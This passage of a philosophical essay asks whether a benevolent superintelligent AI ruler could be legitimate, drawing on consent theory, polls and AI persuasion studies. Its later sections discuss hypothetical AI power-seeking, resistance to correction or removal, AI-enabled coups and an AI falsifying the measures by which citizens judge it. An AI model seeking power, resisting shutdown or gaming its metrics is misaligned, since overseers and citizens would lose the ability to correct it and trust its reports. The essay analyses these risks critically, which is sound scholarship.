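This reply works only if the chance of interference stays very small over a lifetime. If a ruler has a 1% chance each year of turning on a particular citizen, the chance that he does so at least once in forty years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Few critics of dictators have faced a risk that low. Kramer and Carter can therefore agree with Pettit that nearly every actual dictatorship makes people less free, but they disagree with him about a ruler who is almost certain not to interfere.

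Pettit replies that the giant's neighbours still depend on his will, however reliable it is. But in any society, people's neighbours could band together and overpower them, and so could the army. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, no constitution could make them free. Pettit's defenders answer that an unorganised crowd can't dominate anyone, because it can't act as one. That seems right about crowds, but it doesn't apply to an army, which is already organised.

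Unlike a dictator, the giant also gives no orders. A dictator taxes people, makes laws and jails those who break them. Kramer and Carter would count all of this as reducing freedom, just as they would if a democracy did it. The example therefore gives more support to the idea that people could be free alongside an immensely powerful AI that left them alone than to the idea that they could be free under one that governed them.

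### Kolodny on having no superior

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny is also unconvinced by Pettit's account of freedom. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people really object to inferiority, and that each of us has a claim not to be set beneath another person. On this view, the kindly master wrongs the slave by being his master, no matter how likely he is to interfere.

Kolodny doesn't object to every superior. A manager's power over her employee is much less objectionable because it is limited. She can give orders only about work and during working hours. The employee can resign, and outside the office they have one vote each and obey the same laws. An absolute ruler's power has none of these limits, since it can reach any part of life and he answers to nobody. A kind ruler is still a superior, so Kolodny's objection would hold even against a perfect human ruler. It is less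 clear that it would hold against a machine, because Kolodny is concerned with inferiority to other people.

It is hard to know how much this complaint should count. Someone whose child needs medicine might reasonably care far more about the medicine than about having a superior. Kolodny can accept that, because he thinks something more urgent can outweigh the claim against inferiority.

### Mill's exception and its colonial use

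Mill did not apply his own objection to everyone. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it (quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *John Stuart Mill on Benevolent Dictators*). In a later chapter of *Representative Government*, he applied the same test to colonies and held that "a vigorous despotism" was the best way to train some peoples. Mill had worked until 1858 for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

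The exception is consistent with his reasons. He opposed despotism mainly because it stunts people, so he had less reason to oppose it where he thought it would help them develop. He also thought it should end once people could learn through free discussion. But British officials decided when Indians had reached that point, and Indians who disagreed had no vote. Atatürk's defenders face the same problem when they describe him as a tutor. The British had even less claim to the role, because they were foreigners who profited from the colony.

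British rule in India also did badly by Mill's standard. In 1951, four years after British rule ended, fewer than one Indian in five could read. That winter India held a general election in which every adult could vote. In the 1977 election, voters removed Indira Gandhi's government, which had suspended civil liberties for nearly two years. These elections are hard to explain if most Indians were unready for self-government.

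Mill's exception covers only people who lack a minimum ability to improve through free discussion. Adults who have that ability keep it even if a superintelligence is cleverer than they are, so a defender of AI rule can't invoke the exception by arguing that all of humanity is unready by comparison.

### Preferring welfare to a vote

Many people would give up a say in government for safety and a decent income. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects more personal freedom than a meddling democracy would. A woman who wants to run her shop, practise her religion and ignore politics could reasonably prefer the despot. Millions of people have moved to the Gulf monarchies, where they can't vote, because the pay is better.

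This is a good reply to anyone who thinks, as Mill sometimes seems to, that a full life has to include public affairs. It works less well against the objections from status. An engineer who moves to Dubai makes the trade only for herself, and she can usually go home. A ruler who imposes the same trade on a whole country also takes the vote from people who wanted to keep it. The shopkeeper could ignore politics in a democracy too, but under the despot she can't take it up again when, for instance, the government plans a motorway through her shop.

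The ruler may also have partly shaped her preference. Mill described subjects whose minds are "formed by, and consenting to, this abdication", and a ruler who restricts the press can keep people from wanting anything else.

### How much the objections from status weigh

If a ruler were flawless, people would have no reason to fear his mistakes or his successors. They could still object, as Diderot and Kant did, that he treated their rights as his to give or withhold. They could also object, as Pettit and Kolodny do, that they had a master.

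Suppose two countries have identical laws, hospitals and incomes, but only one country's people can remove their government. If the objections from status are right, those people are better placed even if they never use that power. Most of us would probably agree and choose to live there. That choice is much less obvious if the other country's ruler could prevent 10,000 deaths a year that an elected government could not, because letting people die to avoid having a superior seems hard to defend, at least to those who would die.

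However, a wrong is still a wrong when something more urgent outweighs it. In Simmons's terms, saving those 10,000 lives might justify the ruler's power without making it legitimate, and he would owe it to his subjects to give up that power as soon as they could do so without him.

People would also need to know that the ruler was flawless. His record couldn't prove this, because a ruler who will fail later could have the same record so far. His subjects would therefore still have reason to want a way to remove him.

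## What would count as consent

In Pettit's example, a friend who hides your cigarettes does you no wrong, because you asked her to. If people agreed in the same way to live under a ruler they couldn't remove, the objections from status would be much weaker. On Simmons's view, the ruler would then have a right to rule as well as a good record. Admirers of the three leaders often assume that people did agree, or would have. Turks still honour Atatürk, many former Yugoslavs miss Tito, and Singaporeans kept re-electing Lee's party.

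A patient's agreement to surgery shows what valid consent requires. She has to know roughly what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong. She needs a real alternative, such as waiting or seeing another surgeon. She must also be able to stop the operation by refusing, without being punished for it. Even then, her consent covers only what she agreed to, so agreeing to have her appendix removed doesn't allow the surgeon to take a kidney.

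### Saying yes

Hardly anyone has expressly agreed to be governed. Immigrants who swear an oath of citizenship have, but most citizens were born in the country. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compared five theories of political consent and found the same lack of consent in automated government. Officials already use algorithms to help make decisions about welfare and policing, and the people affected rarely agree to this or have a good way to contest it.

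A referendum is the closest a whole population comes to giving explicit consent. But Lee's referendum on merger with Malaya had no option to reject it, so a vote for one of the options showed which one a person preferred but not whether they consented to merger.

Singapore's general elections are better evidence, though in 1980 nobody stood against the PAP in 37 of 75 seats. In contested seats, most people who voted for the party probably wanted it to govern. In 2015 opponents contested every seat for the first time since independence, and the PAP still won about 70% of the vote. Lee had died that March, which may have helped, but the result suggests much of the earlier support was sincere too.

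Those voters agreed to a term of about five years, after which they could change their minds. They did not agree to give up that choice, and the 37% who voted against the PAP in 1988 did not agree even to the term.

### Staying put

John Locke knew that few people explicitly agree to be governed, so he argued that people can consent tacitly, by what they do. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he wrote that anyone who enjoys a country's protection agrees to obey its laws while there, even someone "barely travelling freely on the highway".

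David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no free choice to leave his country. He said we might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though someone carried him aboard while he slept and he would drown if he jumped off.

Silence can still be consent. Simmons gives the example of a meeting whose chair proposes a new date and asks for objections. If everyone understands the question, has time to speak and risks nothing serious by objecting, those who keep quiet have agreed. Living in a country is rarely like this, because no one asks the question and a person who leaves may lose her job, language and family.

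Yugoslavia came somewhat closer to rule by consent than its communist neighbours after the 1960s, because its citizens could go abroad to work. But most of those who left wanted better wages, and most who stayed did so for reasons unrelated to Tito. Singaporeans could also emigrate, but their staying is similarly limited evidence of consent.

If a single AI governed the whole world, staying under its rule would not be even weak evidence of consent. Locke thought that a person who had consented only tacitly was free to give up his land and join another country. If there were no other country, everyone would be in the position of the man in Hume's example, who was carried onto a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

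### What people would have agreed to

Defenders can argue instead from hypothetical consent, which means that sensible people would have agreed if someone had asked them. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weak kind of contract. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know what it was worth. If he learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, a court can't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

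Hypothetical consent matters when people can't be asked. Surgeons operate on an unconscious stranger because almost anyone would want them to. But they act on a guess about her wishes only until she wakes up, and if she carries a card refusing blood transfusions, the card counts for more than the guess. Unlike the unconscious patient, Turks in 1925 and Singaporeans in 1963 could be asked, and some of them were refusing.

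Dworkin conceded that imagining a contract can help show that an arrangement is fair. If everyone would have agreed to a policy, there were presumably good reasons for it. The imagined agreement adds no support beyond those reasons, which amount to what Simmons calls a justification.

### Gratitude afterwards

More than 400,000 people filed past Lee's coffin in 2015, and many queued for hours. If people thank a ruler later, perhaps their thanks can make up for the consent they never gave. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposed something like this for parents in *Paternalism* (1972). He argued that a parent may overrule a child partly because the child will probably come to see that the parent was right.

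Similarly, in law, if an employee buys a van without permission, the employer can approve the purchase afterwards and must then pay for it. But her approval counts only if she knows the main facts and is free to send the van back. Gratitude to a dead ruler meets neither condition very well, since his government controlled much of what people know about him and nobody can undo his rule. Grateful people also can't approve his rule on behalf of everyone else. A Singaporean who loves her flat can forgive the government for moving her parents out of their village, but she can't forgive it on behalf of Chia Thye Poh, and nobody can approve the bombing of Dersim on behalf of the people it killed.

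A ruler can also produce the gratitude himself, as when prisoners on Goli Otok had to thank the party for re-educating them. Simmons's objection to perceived legitimacy therefore applies to later thanks as well.

### Reverence, nostalgia and hidden opinions

A population can look more willing than it is for two reasons. People may hide what they really think because of what others might do, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). They may also adapt by ceasing to want what they can't have, as the philosopher Jon Elster discussed in *Sour Grapes* (1983). A secret ballot protects people who are hiding their opinions, but it doesn't help when people's opinions have changed to fit their situation.

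Kuran's theory also explains why a ruler can look popular until just before he falls. Suppose ten people all want him gone. One will say so whatever happens. The second and third will each speak only after two others have, the fourth after three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only one person speaks, so a visitor would conclude that 90% support the ruler. Then the second person becomes slightly braver and will speak after only one other has. She speaks, so the third joins in, then the fourth, and soon all ten have spoken, though their private opinions of the ruler never changed.

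In Turkey, sirens sound at 9.05 every 10 November, the minute of Atatürk's death, and people stop their cars and stand in silence. Some of this reverence is taught. Until 2013, primary-school pupils recited a daily oath that in its later versions promised Atatürk to follow the path he had opened. The law against insulting him also discourages open dissent. But recent governments have often been cool towards his secular legacy, and many Turks honour him partly to protest against them, which fear doesn't explain well. The reverence is probably sincere for millions of people, but they can't consent on behalf of the great-grandparents he ruled. Much of it is also for the general who kept the country independent, and it doesn't show whether they would accept a ruler who closed the party they vote for.

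Nostalgia for Yugoslavia is easier to measure. In a poll published in 2017, Gallup asked people in seven successor states whether the breakup had done their own country more harm or good.

| | More harm | More good |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 81% | 4% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 77% | 6% |
| Montenegro | 65% | 15% |
| Macedonia | 61% | 12% |
| Slovenia | 45% | 41% |
| Croatia | 23% | 55% |
| Kosovo | 10% | 75% |

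By then nobody risked prison for criticising Tito, so preference falsification probably explains little of this. But the question was about the breakup, which for Bosnians meant a war that killed about 100,000 people. Someone can regret that war without wishing that Tito had been impossible to remove. The answers also differ sharply between nations, and if they counted as votes on his rule, Croatia and Kosovo would have voted against it.

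### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

An AI might be far better than any earlier ruler at working out what people would agree to. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a powerful AI the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. This works much like hypothetical consent, though he did not offer it as a theory of consent.

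His simplest example is a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B respects his wish, even though he asked for box A. Yudkowsky then extended the idea to changes in a person's character and to everyone at once. The AI would predict how each person's wishes would develop and act only where the predicted wishes agreed, or "cohered". It should need less agreement to stop something than to do it. He also considered a human "last judge" who could look at the predicted result and veto it. He soon regarded the paper as out of date, but people still discuss the idea as a possible goal for a superintelligence.

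The proposal is attractive because it doesn't make today's prejudices permanent and gives the AI's makers no special say. The box example is also convincing, because the man would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was.

That test gets harder to apply the more the predicted person differs from the real one. Suppose a farmer wants to keep her farm, but the AI predicts that after a thousand years of reflection she would see farming as a waste of her abilities. Telling her one more fact wouldn't let her confirm this. She refuses to give up the farm, and the wiser woman who would agree to it doesn't exist. Ronald Dworkin's objection applies more strongly to her case than to his own example of the painting, because there he really would have agreed on Monday.

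Predicting what people want from what they do can mislead, because, as Lechterman points out in *The Perfect Politician*, data on our impulse-buying and late-night scrolling may record our vices better than our values. He discusses an argument that people ruled by an AI would feel alienated from a world they had no part in making, even if it suited their interests. He thinks many might accept this alienation in exchange for much less injustice.

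A group also does not always have one collective wish. Suppose a town can afford only one of a school, a road or a park, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

- One group prefers the school, then the road, then the park.
- Another prefers the road, then the park, then the school.
- The last prefers the park, then the school, then the road.

Suppose an AI must decide whether to build a school, a road or a park. Two-thirds of people prefer the school to the road, two-thirds prefer the road to the park, and two-thirds prefer the park to the school. If the AI compares the school with the road and then the winner with the park, it builds the park. If it starts with the road and the park, it builds the school. Yudkowsky's AI would presumably do nothing in such a conflict, but somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough and whose wishes to include. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated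 Collective Judgements*, argue that a group's will has no form independent of the procedure used to find it. They think AI summaries of public opinion can help people understand one another, but warn against using them to make binding decisions.

The greatest difficulty is that people would have only the superintelligence's word that humanity would, on reflection, want it to rule. Yudkowsky's idea works better as an account of what a good AI should aim at. An AI with that aim would have to ask people for their consent if, on reflection, they would still insist on being asked.

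### What people tell pollsters about AI rule

Pollsters can ask people directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) covered eight countries. Its *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) used a different question and seemed to find twice as much support. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) reports a poll sponsored by the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank. The Spectator, a British magazine, commissioned another poll from Merlin Strategy. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs online surveys called Global Dialogues, in which people also vote on each other's answers. Two blog essays, Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) and Koenfucius's *Rule by AI* (2026), report results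 from the American polling firm Blue Rose Research.

| Source | When and whom | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University | January 2021; 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the US | Have fewer members of parliament and give those seats to an algorithm with access to your data "to maximise your interests"? | For: 51% of Europeans, 75% of Chinese. Against: 60% of Americans |
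| Rasmussen Reports | 31 October–2 November 2025; 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39 | If AI keeps improving, take power from most lawmakers and let an advanced AI control most public policy? | 41% for, 49% against |
| The Spectator | Late 2025; 2,000 UK adults | Who would do a better job of running the country? | Prime minister 51%, AI 49% |
| CIP | Ninth round; 1,103 people in 69 countries | How would you most like community decisions handled? | AI decides for me: 3.7%. A human decides for me: 8.4%. AI helps me understand and I decide: 49.7% |
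| CIP | The same round | Should AI decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it is more accurate? | Never: 65.8% |
| Teslo, on Blue Rose | Published November 2026; just over 2,000 US adults | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Koenfucius, on Blue Rose | The same poll | A carefree life like that of well-kept "pet dogs", with little role or control | Two-thirds reject it |

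The most favourable result is also the easiest to misread. IE promised respondents that the algorithm would serve their interests, which is what people would need to find out, and gave them no "don't know" option. Its question proposed giving AI only some of the seats in parliament, but the report's summary page says that Europeans support "replacing their parliamentarians". With about 250 people per country on average, each national figure could easily be off by six percentage points. Only about a third of the Europeans in the same survey wanted an AI instead of a civil servant to decide on their welfare payments. People who supported AI in parliament but not for welfare decisions may have been expressing their opinion of politicians.

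Discontent with politicians probably affected the other polls too. The questionnaire published by Rasmussen Reports (2025) included a statement that many Americans were unhappy with their officials, just before the question of whether AI should replace those officials. The Spectator's question made people choose between an AI and one unpopular prime minister, Keir Starmer, and people can think an AI would do a better job without agreeing to obey it.

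CIP's results show that difference most clearly. In the ninth round, 36.6% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, but hardly any wanted an AI to decide for the community. One explanation with broad support was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. The sample was mostly young and online, so it should have been friendlier to AI than the general public.

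CIP's other figures need some care. Agnew, its research director, reports that 37% of people think AI could make better decisions than their government, while CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports 58% for what looks like almost the same question. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* also reports 58%, but for people who trust chatbots more than their representatives. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which draws on rounds of about a thousand people each, found that respondents trusted chatbots but not the companies that make them. Someone who would accept the chatbot but not the company hasn't agreed to be ruled by a system the company can retrain.

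The Blue Rose results lean the other way, but so does the wording of at least one question. It compares people to dogs, which encourages them to say no, much as a promise to maximise their interests encourages a yes. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, accused an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI of being a search for messages that help the Democratic Party. That complaint was about a different poll, but it is a reason for caution.

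The political scientist König described earlier research on AI in politics as sparse, with findings that ranged from considerable scepticism to remarkable enthusiasm, and that description is still fair. The polls show that a substantial minority, especially among the young, would consider giving AI great power. But the IE, Rasmussen and Spectator questions left out whether people could take the power back, so even a "yes" is not agreement to an AI ruler.

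### When the candidate can change the voters' minds

An AI may also change people's opinions about AI rule. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or OpenAI's model GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where there was a difference.

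Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference here. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to pack its answers with information also helped. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and those who had disagreed at the start by about 26. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in that setup nearly a third of the factual claims were wrong. Over a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

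Experiments before real elections gave similar results. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for leading candidates before votes in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, a conversation moved opposing voters by about ten percentage points. The largest effect in the American presidential race was about four points.

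An AI that talked to every opponent of a handover could decide a referendum by persuading one in ten of them to switch sides. If 46% of voters favoured the handover and 54% opposed it, support would rise by 5.4 points to 51.4%.

Persuasion doesn't always spoil consent. A patient who changes her mind because the surgeon explains the risks properly has given better consent than before, and the models persuaded people largely by giving them information. The experiments also paid participants for their attention, and in a real campaign other AIs and other people would argue against the models. But the models in these studies are far weaker than today's.

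A vote is evidence that people want something only if they would probably have voted differently had they not wanted it. If an AI could win the vote whether or not its rule would be good for people, its victory would mostly show how persuasive it was. The vote would be better evidence if neither the AI nor its maker controlled what voters heard, and if the AI's opponents had equally capable help. A second vote some months later would also help, since part of the effect of persuasion fades.

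### A vote that cannot be undone

Suppose all this went well, and a well-informed majority voted to give an AI permanent power. Mill's best-known argument against such a choice is about a single person who sells himself into slavery. In *On Liberty* he wrote that such a contract should be void. We normally respect a person's choices because we value his freedom, but by selling himself he gives up all later use of it. Mill thought freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free".

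Selling oneself into slavery differs from other choices people can't undo, such as donating a kidney or having a child, because those close off some options but leave people in control of their later decisions. Permanently handing power to an AI resembles the slave's contract in this respect. However, a gentle AI might leave people free to run most of their private lives, and a defender could say that they would be giving up only a vote that rarely decides anything.

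Jean-Jacques Rousseau applied the argument to whole peoples in *The Social Contract* (1762). He answered the claim that a despot gives his subjects peace in return for their liberty by saying that there is peace in dungeons too. He added that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived quietly while they waited for him to eat them. That reply is about risk, so it fails if the ruler really is harmless, but Rousseau's other arguments don't depend on the ruler's character.

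One problem concerns the people who vote no. Rousseau asked how a hundred people who want a master could have the right to vote for ten who don't. He argued that a majority can bind a minority only if everyone has already accepted majority rule. Thomas Hobbes had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that anyone who joins an assembly to choose a sovereign tacitly agrees to accept the majority's choice, and that subjects can't later take the power back. Hobbes has a point about ordinary votes, since no group could act if every member had a veto. But losers usually accept a vote because they might win the next one, and after this vote there would be no next one. In a worldwide vote, the losers would also have nowhere to move. If 90% of the world's roughly six billion adults voted yes, 600 million people would live under a ruler they had refused.

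Later generations would have no say. Locke wrote that a father can't "by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity", and Rousseau agreed that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. Half the people in the world are younger than about 31, so within twenty years of a vote, most people alive would have been too young to take part or not yet born.

Every generation binds the next to some extent, by going to war, building cities or writing constitutions. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or human dignity. But that rule protects later Germans' ability to govern themselves, which a permanent handover would take away. A harder objection is that refusing a handover might be irreversible too. If only an AI with permanent power could prevent human extinction, refusing would also decide matters for people not yet born.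 That might justify the handover, just as saving 10,000 lives a year might justify a flawless ruler, but it wouldn't mean that those people had agreed to it.

Rousseau pointed out that an arbitrary government could be legitimate only if each generation were free to accept or reject it, and that it would then no longer be arbitrary. An AI that had to win a fair vote every ten years, and would leave if it lost, might govern by consent. But it wouldn't be the kind of unaccountable ruler at issue here, because people could remove it.

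Voters would need more than a legal right to remove the AI. After it had run the courts, the hospitals and the power grid for decades, few people might still know how to run them, and voters would keep the AI because they couldn't manage without it. Like the passenger on Hume's ship, they would be unable to leave, even though they had chosen to board. It therefore matters when people are asked. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* demands that nobody develop superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support. The demand is about building such a system, not being governed by one, but people can refuse much more easily before it exists than after they depend on it.

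## Which premises hold when the ruler is an AI

Whatever people decide about consent, the case for AI rule also depends on the prediction that an AI would have intentions at least as good as those of Atatürk, Tito and Lee, and would know more than they did. The obvious reason to expect this is that an AI might have none of the weaknesses of human rulers, who are often greedy and badly informed, depend on officials who lie to them, and eventually die. But some of these weaknesses have also protected people from their rulers.

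### Self-interest

An AI ruler would lack the most common motives for corruption, since it has no use for a villa and no children to enrich. Tito kept several villas and an island retreat, and Bokassa spent a fortune on his coronation as emperor. An AI might also have less reason to cling to power. A dictator who steps down may face trial or lose his money, but those threats would matter little to an AI.

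An AI could still want power as a means to something else. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales sets out the usual argument that money and control help with almost any goal, so systems that pursue goals may try to get them. An AI whose goal was to end malaria would get further if it ran every health ministry, and further still if nobody could remove it. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions, but he thinks the possibility deserves study. If the argument is right, even an AI with a kind goal might resist removal.

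Greedy rulers have also had a reason to protect their subjects to some extent, since Olson's stationary bandit needs his subjects alive and working. An AI that controlled enough robots and power stations could manage without people. Its subjects would then depend entirely on its having the right aims, because it would lose nothing by neglecting them.

### Knowledge

Mill objected that a despot has only twenty-four hours in a day. An AI's clearest advantage over a human ruler would be that it could read every hospital's records and every complaint about a bus route within hours.

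But knowing more doesn't remove the need for hard choices. Anyone who uses software to predict threats must decide how suspicious someone has to look before the police act, as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) explains. Suppose a country of ten million people contains 1,000 who are planning violence. With a low threshold, the software might flag 900 of them along with 1% of everyone else, which is about 100,000 innocent people. With a high threshold, it might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss half of the plotters. According to the article, governments facing this choice tend to tighten control and then abruptly loosen it, as China has done.

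Lee's government faced a version of this choice in Operation Coldstore, when it detained people without proof that they were conspirators. A superintelligence would presumably detain fewer innocent people and miss fewer attackers. But as long as it made any mistakes, it would have to decide how many innocent people to lock up to prevent one attack, and it couldn't settle that with more data.

### Governing without officials

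Human rulers can't govern alone, and the people they rely on may betray them. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) describes a trade-off between loyalty and competence. The general most likely to win a war is also best placed to launch a coup, so dictators promote mediocre people they trust and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue in a joint article that dictators can escape this trade-off by using AI to watch their officials more closely or to replace them.

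Governments have started to try using AI to monitor officials and to run government operations. A Chinese system called Zero Trust looked for corruption by comparing records in over 150 official databases, and it flagged 8,700 officials for possibly stealing public money or favouring relatives. Under pressure from those officials, local governments began to withdraw the system in 2019. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of the federal government's operations within two years.

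Gunitsky and Schneier think a dictator who automates his staff will come to depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. He can't judge their work, and they influence which warnings reach him. During a coup, they could side with the challenger and delay an alert by a few hours. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and later auctioned off the empire. Gunitsky adds that most autocracies would have to rent their AI from abroad, which would make them dependent on foreigners. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 30 June.

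An AI ruler would need engineers too, at least at first, and its subjects might welcome that because the engineers could stop it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, deny that even human-level AI promises a bureaucracy without humans. Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future and mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects AI systems to become fully autonomous soon. An AI that could repair its own data centres and train its own replacement would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

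Such an AI would escape the trade-off between loyalty and competence, so it could govern better. But reluctant officials also restrain rulers. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls those who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate "democracy's quiet sentinels". In Turkey in 1926, discontent in the army helped save four generals from being hanged. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, similarly argues that even a regime whose surveillance sees everything needs people to enforce its orders, and they can shirk or disobey.

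This restraint often fails, as it did in Dersim, where soldiers carried out the killing. Still, a ruler who needs thousands of people to obey an order has to consider that some may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that an AI workforce could be loyal only to the leaders at the top. The same would be true of a workforce of copies of the ruler.

### Succession and removal

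An AI doesn't age, which seems to answer Diderot's fear about a good despot's successors. It also means that death wouldn't end an AI's bad reign the way it ended Mao's.

An AI ruler removes the fear of a bad successor only if the AI stays the same. AI companies now replace their leading models every few months. If they updated an AI ruler as often, it would have several successors a year, each chosen by the people who trained it. If nobody updated it, its mistakes would last as long as it ruled. For example, an AI trained on the mainstream moral views of 1900 might still deny women the vote.

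People have removed human rulers through elections, revolts and coups. Today's AI systems are much easier to remove than any dictator, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed. A superintelligence that ran the government would be far harder to remove. Rost considers three ways people might keep the ability to correct or shut down an AI far more capable than they are.

- The AI might value being corrected. But making sure that it does is part of the alignment problem, which nobody has solved for such a system.
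- Engineers might build limits that no amount of intelligence could get around. Nobody has shown how to do this either.
- The AI might be too weak to escape its limits, but then it wouldn't be the vastly superior ruler that its supporters want.

Rost also allows that an AI might accept correction because it had concluded that governing well requires people's trust. That would be welcome, but people could remove the AI only as long as it held that opinion. The subjects of Mill's despot who tolerated opposition likewise depended on his willingness to keep tolerating it.

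### Rost on rulers with minds unlike ours

Rost thinks theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which nobody needed to state because it had always been true. Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the reasons for the laws that bind them. Pettit wanted them to be able to contest what a government does, which requires them to recognize when it acts arbitrarily. Raz wanted them to be able to assess an authority's record. People couldn't do any of this if they were unable to understand the ruler's thinking.

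The problem that interests Rost is AI reasoning that no human mind could follow, even if the AI showed every step. COMPAS, the software that scores defendants for American judges, doesn't raise this problem. Its maker protects its workings as a trade secret, but an expert who saw them could understand them. A judge's 200-page opinion doesn't raise it either, because a patient reader can follow the reasoning, though it is hard.

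To test the assumption, Rost imagines a fairly modest arrangement in which a superintelligence has authority over one defined area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI's role and must renew it regularly. He also assumes the AI at least tries to do its job. He then asks whether the arrangement satisfies six conditions that people usually expect powerful unelected bodies to meet, and compares each with an existing institution.

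| Condition | Existing institution | The problem with a superintelligence | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for its authority | COMPAS in American courts | Nobody can follow its reasons | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face sanctions | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its explanations | Depends on technical progress |
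| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictator | It may be able to resist | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination: people can contest its power | The European Commission | It could get round every check | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' right to object to EU laws | It does everything better, so its role keeps growing | Fails; better design might help |
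| Resilience: government can survive its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Fails; better design might help |

The four conditions marked as failures are the ones Rost calls structural, because they would fail however engineers built the AI. Subsidiarity, for example, could fail gradually. A region lets the AI run its flood defences, and the floods stop. Voters then hand over the water supply, and later housing, because the AI can identify where it is safe to build. In a crisis it exceeds its mandate and saves lives, and voters approve afterwards. People might agree to each step and still find that elected councils had nothing left to decide.

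Rost also argues that the safeguards on a superintelligence would all weaken at once if its overseers couldn't judge what it was doing, because every safeguard would depend on that judgment. With a central bank, the other safeguards still work when one is weak. If the bank explains itself badly, members of parliament can still see whether prices are rising, question the governor and eventually appoint someone else.

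One objection is that Rost took his conditions from democratic theory, so an AI ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results. Central banks largely meet the accountability condition, while COMPAS partly fails the legitimacy condition. That is a fair answer, but he also treats failing a single condition as enough to make a proposal inadequate, while admitting that no existing institution satisfies all six perfectly. By that standard, the European Commission might be inadequate too. His results are more useful as a list of ways in which a superintelligence would be worse than the institutions people already tolerate.

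People can also judge much of what a ruler does without following the ruler's reasoning. They know whether they have a flat and whether the police have taken their neighbour away. Rost answers that a superintelligence could shape the measures by which people judge it. If it ran the hospitals, it could reduce infant deaths on paper by changing how doctors recorded them. Citizens who kept their own count would catch this, however clever the AI was, so they may need independent information more than they need a mind like the ruler's. The three leaders had minds like their citizens', and people still couldn't hold them to account because their governments controlled the police and much of the press.

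Other AI systems might help the overseers keep up. Rost assumes a single AI and suggests that several with different aims could check one another. That would work only if they didn't all make the same mistakes. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine chose whether to request one of two services or wait. With two of the models tested, groups did markedly worse when every agent received the same number than when each received a different one, although the agents chose each service about equally often in both cases. Agents built from one model tend to act alike when they see the same thing, so nine copies assigned to watch a ruler might all miss the same abuse.

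Rost therefore hasn't shown that an AI could never rule rightly. But he does undermine a common defence of AI rule, that people already accept unelected experts such as central bankers. People accept these experts partly because somebody else can tell when they have failed.

### Who would really be ruling

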